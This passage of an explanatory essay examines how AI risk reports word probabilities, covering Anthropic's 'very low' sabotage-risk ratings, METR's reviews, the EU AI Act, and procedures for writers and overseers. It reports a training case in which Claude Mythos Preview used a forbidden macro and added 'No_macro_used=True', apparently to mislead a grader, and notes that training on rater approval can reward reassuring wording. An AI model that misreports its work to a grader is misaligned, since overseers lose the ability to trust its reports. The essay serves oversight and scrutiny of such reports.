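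The same paper shows how much a comparison can depend on a small count. The researchers found signs that a model suspected a test in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, or 4%. They treated this as the approximate background rate and reported that 10 of 16 evaluations exceeded 5%. But the 95% range for 2 in 50 is 0.5% to 14%, which readers can calculate only because the paper gives the count. Evaluations just above 5% may therefore be no different from ordinary use.

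### "Very low" in developers' risk reports

AI developers also put much larger risks into words. In 2025 Anthropic described the risk that its models would sabotage people's work or decisions as "very low but not negligible". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the company's explanation in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic explained that the models pose no "significant risk" of autonomous actions that "contribute significantly" to later catastrophes. This explanation replaces one vague term with another and gives no number.

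Anthropic used the same rating in its February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with no number beside it in the summary table. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from a more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for" previous models. By August, the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A board can tell from these ratings that the risk went up, but not whether it doubled or grew a hundredfold.

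Outside reviewers have examined how the company arrived at one of these phrases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. It asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) makes it possible to follow the answers:

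1. Five of the 16 employees initially chose something other than the lowest answer.
2. Anthropic contacted these five. Four then indicated that the model did not meet the threshold, and one never directly answered the question.
3. The company wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.
4. It used this result as its main support for "very low".

The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR points out that an employee who chose it could have meant any probability below 50%. It recommends adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter their own percentage. It also worries that contacting only the employees whose answers implied a higher risk could have biased the result, although it saw no sign of strong pressure.

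METR considered the evidence in the report inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of public reports of the model automating research in any key field. METR didn't give a number for the risk either. Its criticism was specific to this section, since METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in that report generally clear.

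Outside review also has limits. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of the research section, though it did not do so or remove anything. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, by more than 100 experts, covers the whole field rather than one company's models. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the report as calling AI's overall trajectory "deeply uncertain". The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2026) says the report also considers different paths to 2030, including one where progress slows or levels off. Describing several futures gives a government more to plan with than the phrase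 "deeply uncertain", but the government still needs some idea of how probable each one is.

### Can every risk have a number?

The case for leaving numbers out is reasonable. The auditor can count false reasons in letters, but nobody can run 2,000 trials of an AI catastrophe, so any probability would depend on judgments about how models might behave in situations that have never occurred. Experts might give very different figures, and writing "0.3%" could make a guess look like a measurement. A developer that can't defend a number may think it more honest to write "very low".

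A phrase like "very low" expresses a judgment about probability, and readers will attach their own numbers to it. A board member who takes it to mean 5% and one who takes it to mean one in a million may approve the same report without noticing that they disagree. If experts disagree about the probability, the report can give each expert's estimate or a wide range, and label them as judgments.

A report can give numbers for parts of its argument even when its conclusion has none. Anthropic could have reported how many employees chose each answer before and after the follow-up. A developer that can't estimate a probability can still rank the risk against that of an earlier model and state what evidence would change the rating. "Higher than for previous models" is useful because it makes such a comparison. Anthropic's aim of keeping catastrophic risks "reliably low" across the industry would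 be easier to check if each company stated what would count as failing to do so.

### Wording that wins approval

The bank may train its report writer on readers' ratings. A manager who rates a summary usually does so before anyone can find out whether it was accurate. If false reasons occur in 0.15% of letters and she checks 100 letters, there is an 86% chance that she finds none:

$$(1-0.0015)^{100}\approx 0.86.$$

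Her experience will usually seem to confirm "very rare", however many failures occur across the whole bank. If she also prefers short, reassuring summaries, training the model on her ratings will make such wording more common, even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Peters and Chin-Yee similarly suggest that models may overgeneralize because the people who rate their answers prefer confident and widely applicable ones, but they didn't test this directly. Two other findings are more direct evidence. In research that Ulmer and colleagues cite, reward models gave hedged statements negative scores. Shu and colleagues found that training a model to suit people's preferences produced less useful hints than training it to improve their decisions.

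In one case from Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview wrote a false statement that seems aimed at a grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, during training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. Descriptions of its activations presented the line as a way to mislead the grader, though such descriptions can be wrong about motives.

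Changes in scientific writing also fit the argument, though they are weaker evidence. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in abstracts from machine-learning conferences after language models came into use, but authors' own habits may also have changed.

The models in Zyskind's study, by contrast, were too hesitant. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately but tended to have a larger gap between their judgments and their ordinary answers. If training on approval contributed to this hesitancy, it must sometimes reward cautious wording over confident wording. None of these studies trained a model on overseers' ratings of risk reports, so the incentive problem is still hypothetical for such reports.

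### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware that they may tend to rely on the system too much. Article 86 entitles people affected by a decision to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

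The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month. Article 14 will now apply to listed uses such as credit scoring from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. The date for Article 86 is less clear. It is in a different chapter, which was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the article covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk.

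Neither article requires numbers or specific wording, but a board that has read only "false reasons are very rare" would struggle to show that it understood the system's limits.

### A procedure for the writer

The writer can start with the count and add a phrase only at the end:

| Step | For the test letters | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count | 3 letters with a false reason | Tested: lay readers judge probabilities better from figures than from words |
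| 2. Denominator | 2,000 test letters | Partly tested: rates such as "10 in 100" work about as well as percentages |
| 3. Range | 0.03% to 0.44% | Tested: ranges cost little trust, but readers often ignore their width |
| 4. Comparison | The previous version's result and the expected number in use | Not tested in this form |
| 5. Phrase, if any | "Uncommon" | Partly tested: one experiment supports putting the number first |

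Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and the experiments on individual steps didn't involve boards or regulators.

The comparison needs as much care as the rate. Suppose the previous version of the model gave a false reason in 9 of 2,000 letters. "Failures fell by two-thirds" would be accurate, but chance could easily explain the difference. If both versions were equally reliable, 12 failures would still split at least as unevenly as 9 to 3 about 15% of the time. The finished text might be:

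> In a test of 2,000 letters, 3 gave a false reason for the refusal (0.15%). The true rate for letters like these could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.44%. We would expect about 1,500 false reasons in a million letters, and there could be as many as 4,400. The previous version gave 9 false reasons in 2,000 letters, but the difference could be due to chance.

As with the loan report, ordinary software should insert the figures and any phrases that describe them. In the test by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, even GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 out of 1 for uncertainty phrases, though it scored 0.96 for likelihood phrases. The test also included no probability as low as 0.15%.

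### A procedure for the overseer

An overseer who receives a finished report can work in the opposite direction:

1. **Recover the numbers from the text.** Before looking at the test results, several board members separately write down how many failures they would expect in a million letters. If their answers differ widely, the text needs figures. Researchers use this method to study probability phrases, but nobody has tested it as a routine for boards.

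2. **Compare each claim with the source.** *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes useful questions for this, such as whether a summary drops a "may" or presents a tentative finding as definite. If a language model does the checking, it should look at one claim at a time, in a new session and with the source in front of it. This step has some support from tests. In Zyskind's study, the models had wrongly described 34 papers as nearly answering a question, and they rejected 31 of those descriptions when they checked the papers separately. Singha Roy and colleagues found that asking a model to revise its report without the sources barely improved it, while revising with them helped significantly.

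3. **Ask for an independently written second version.** The second writer should get the full test record but not the first report. If one version opens with the 3 failures and the other with "very rare", the board can ask why the first writer left out the count. Nobody has tested this step with overseers. Agreement between two language models would also prove little, because all six systems in Zyskind's study had the same fault. A second version by a person who knows the tests, or from a fixed template, would be a better check.
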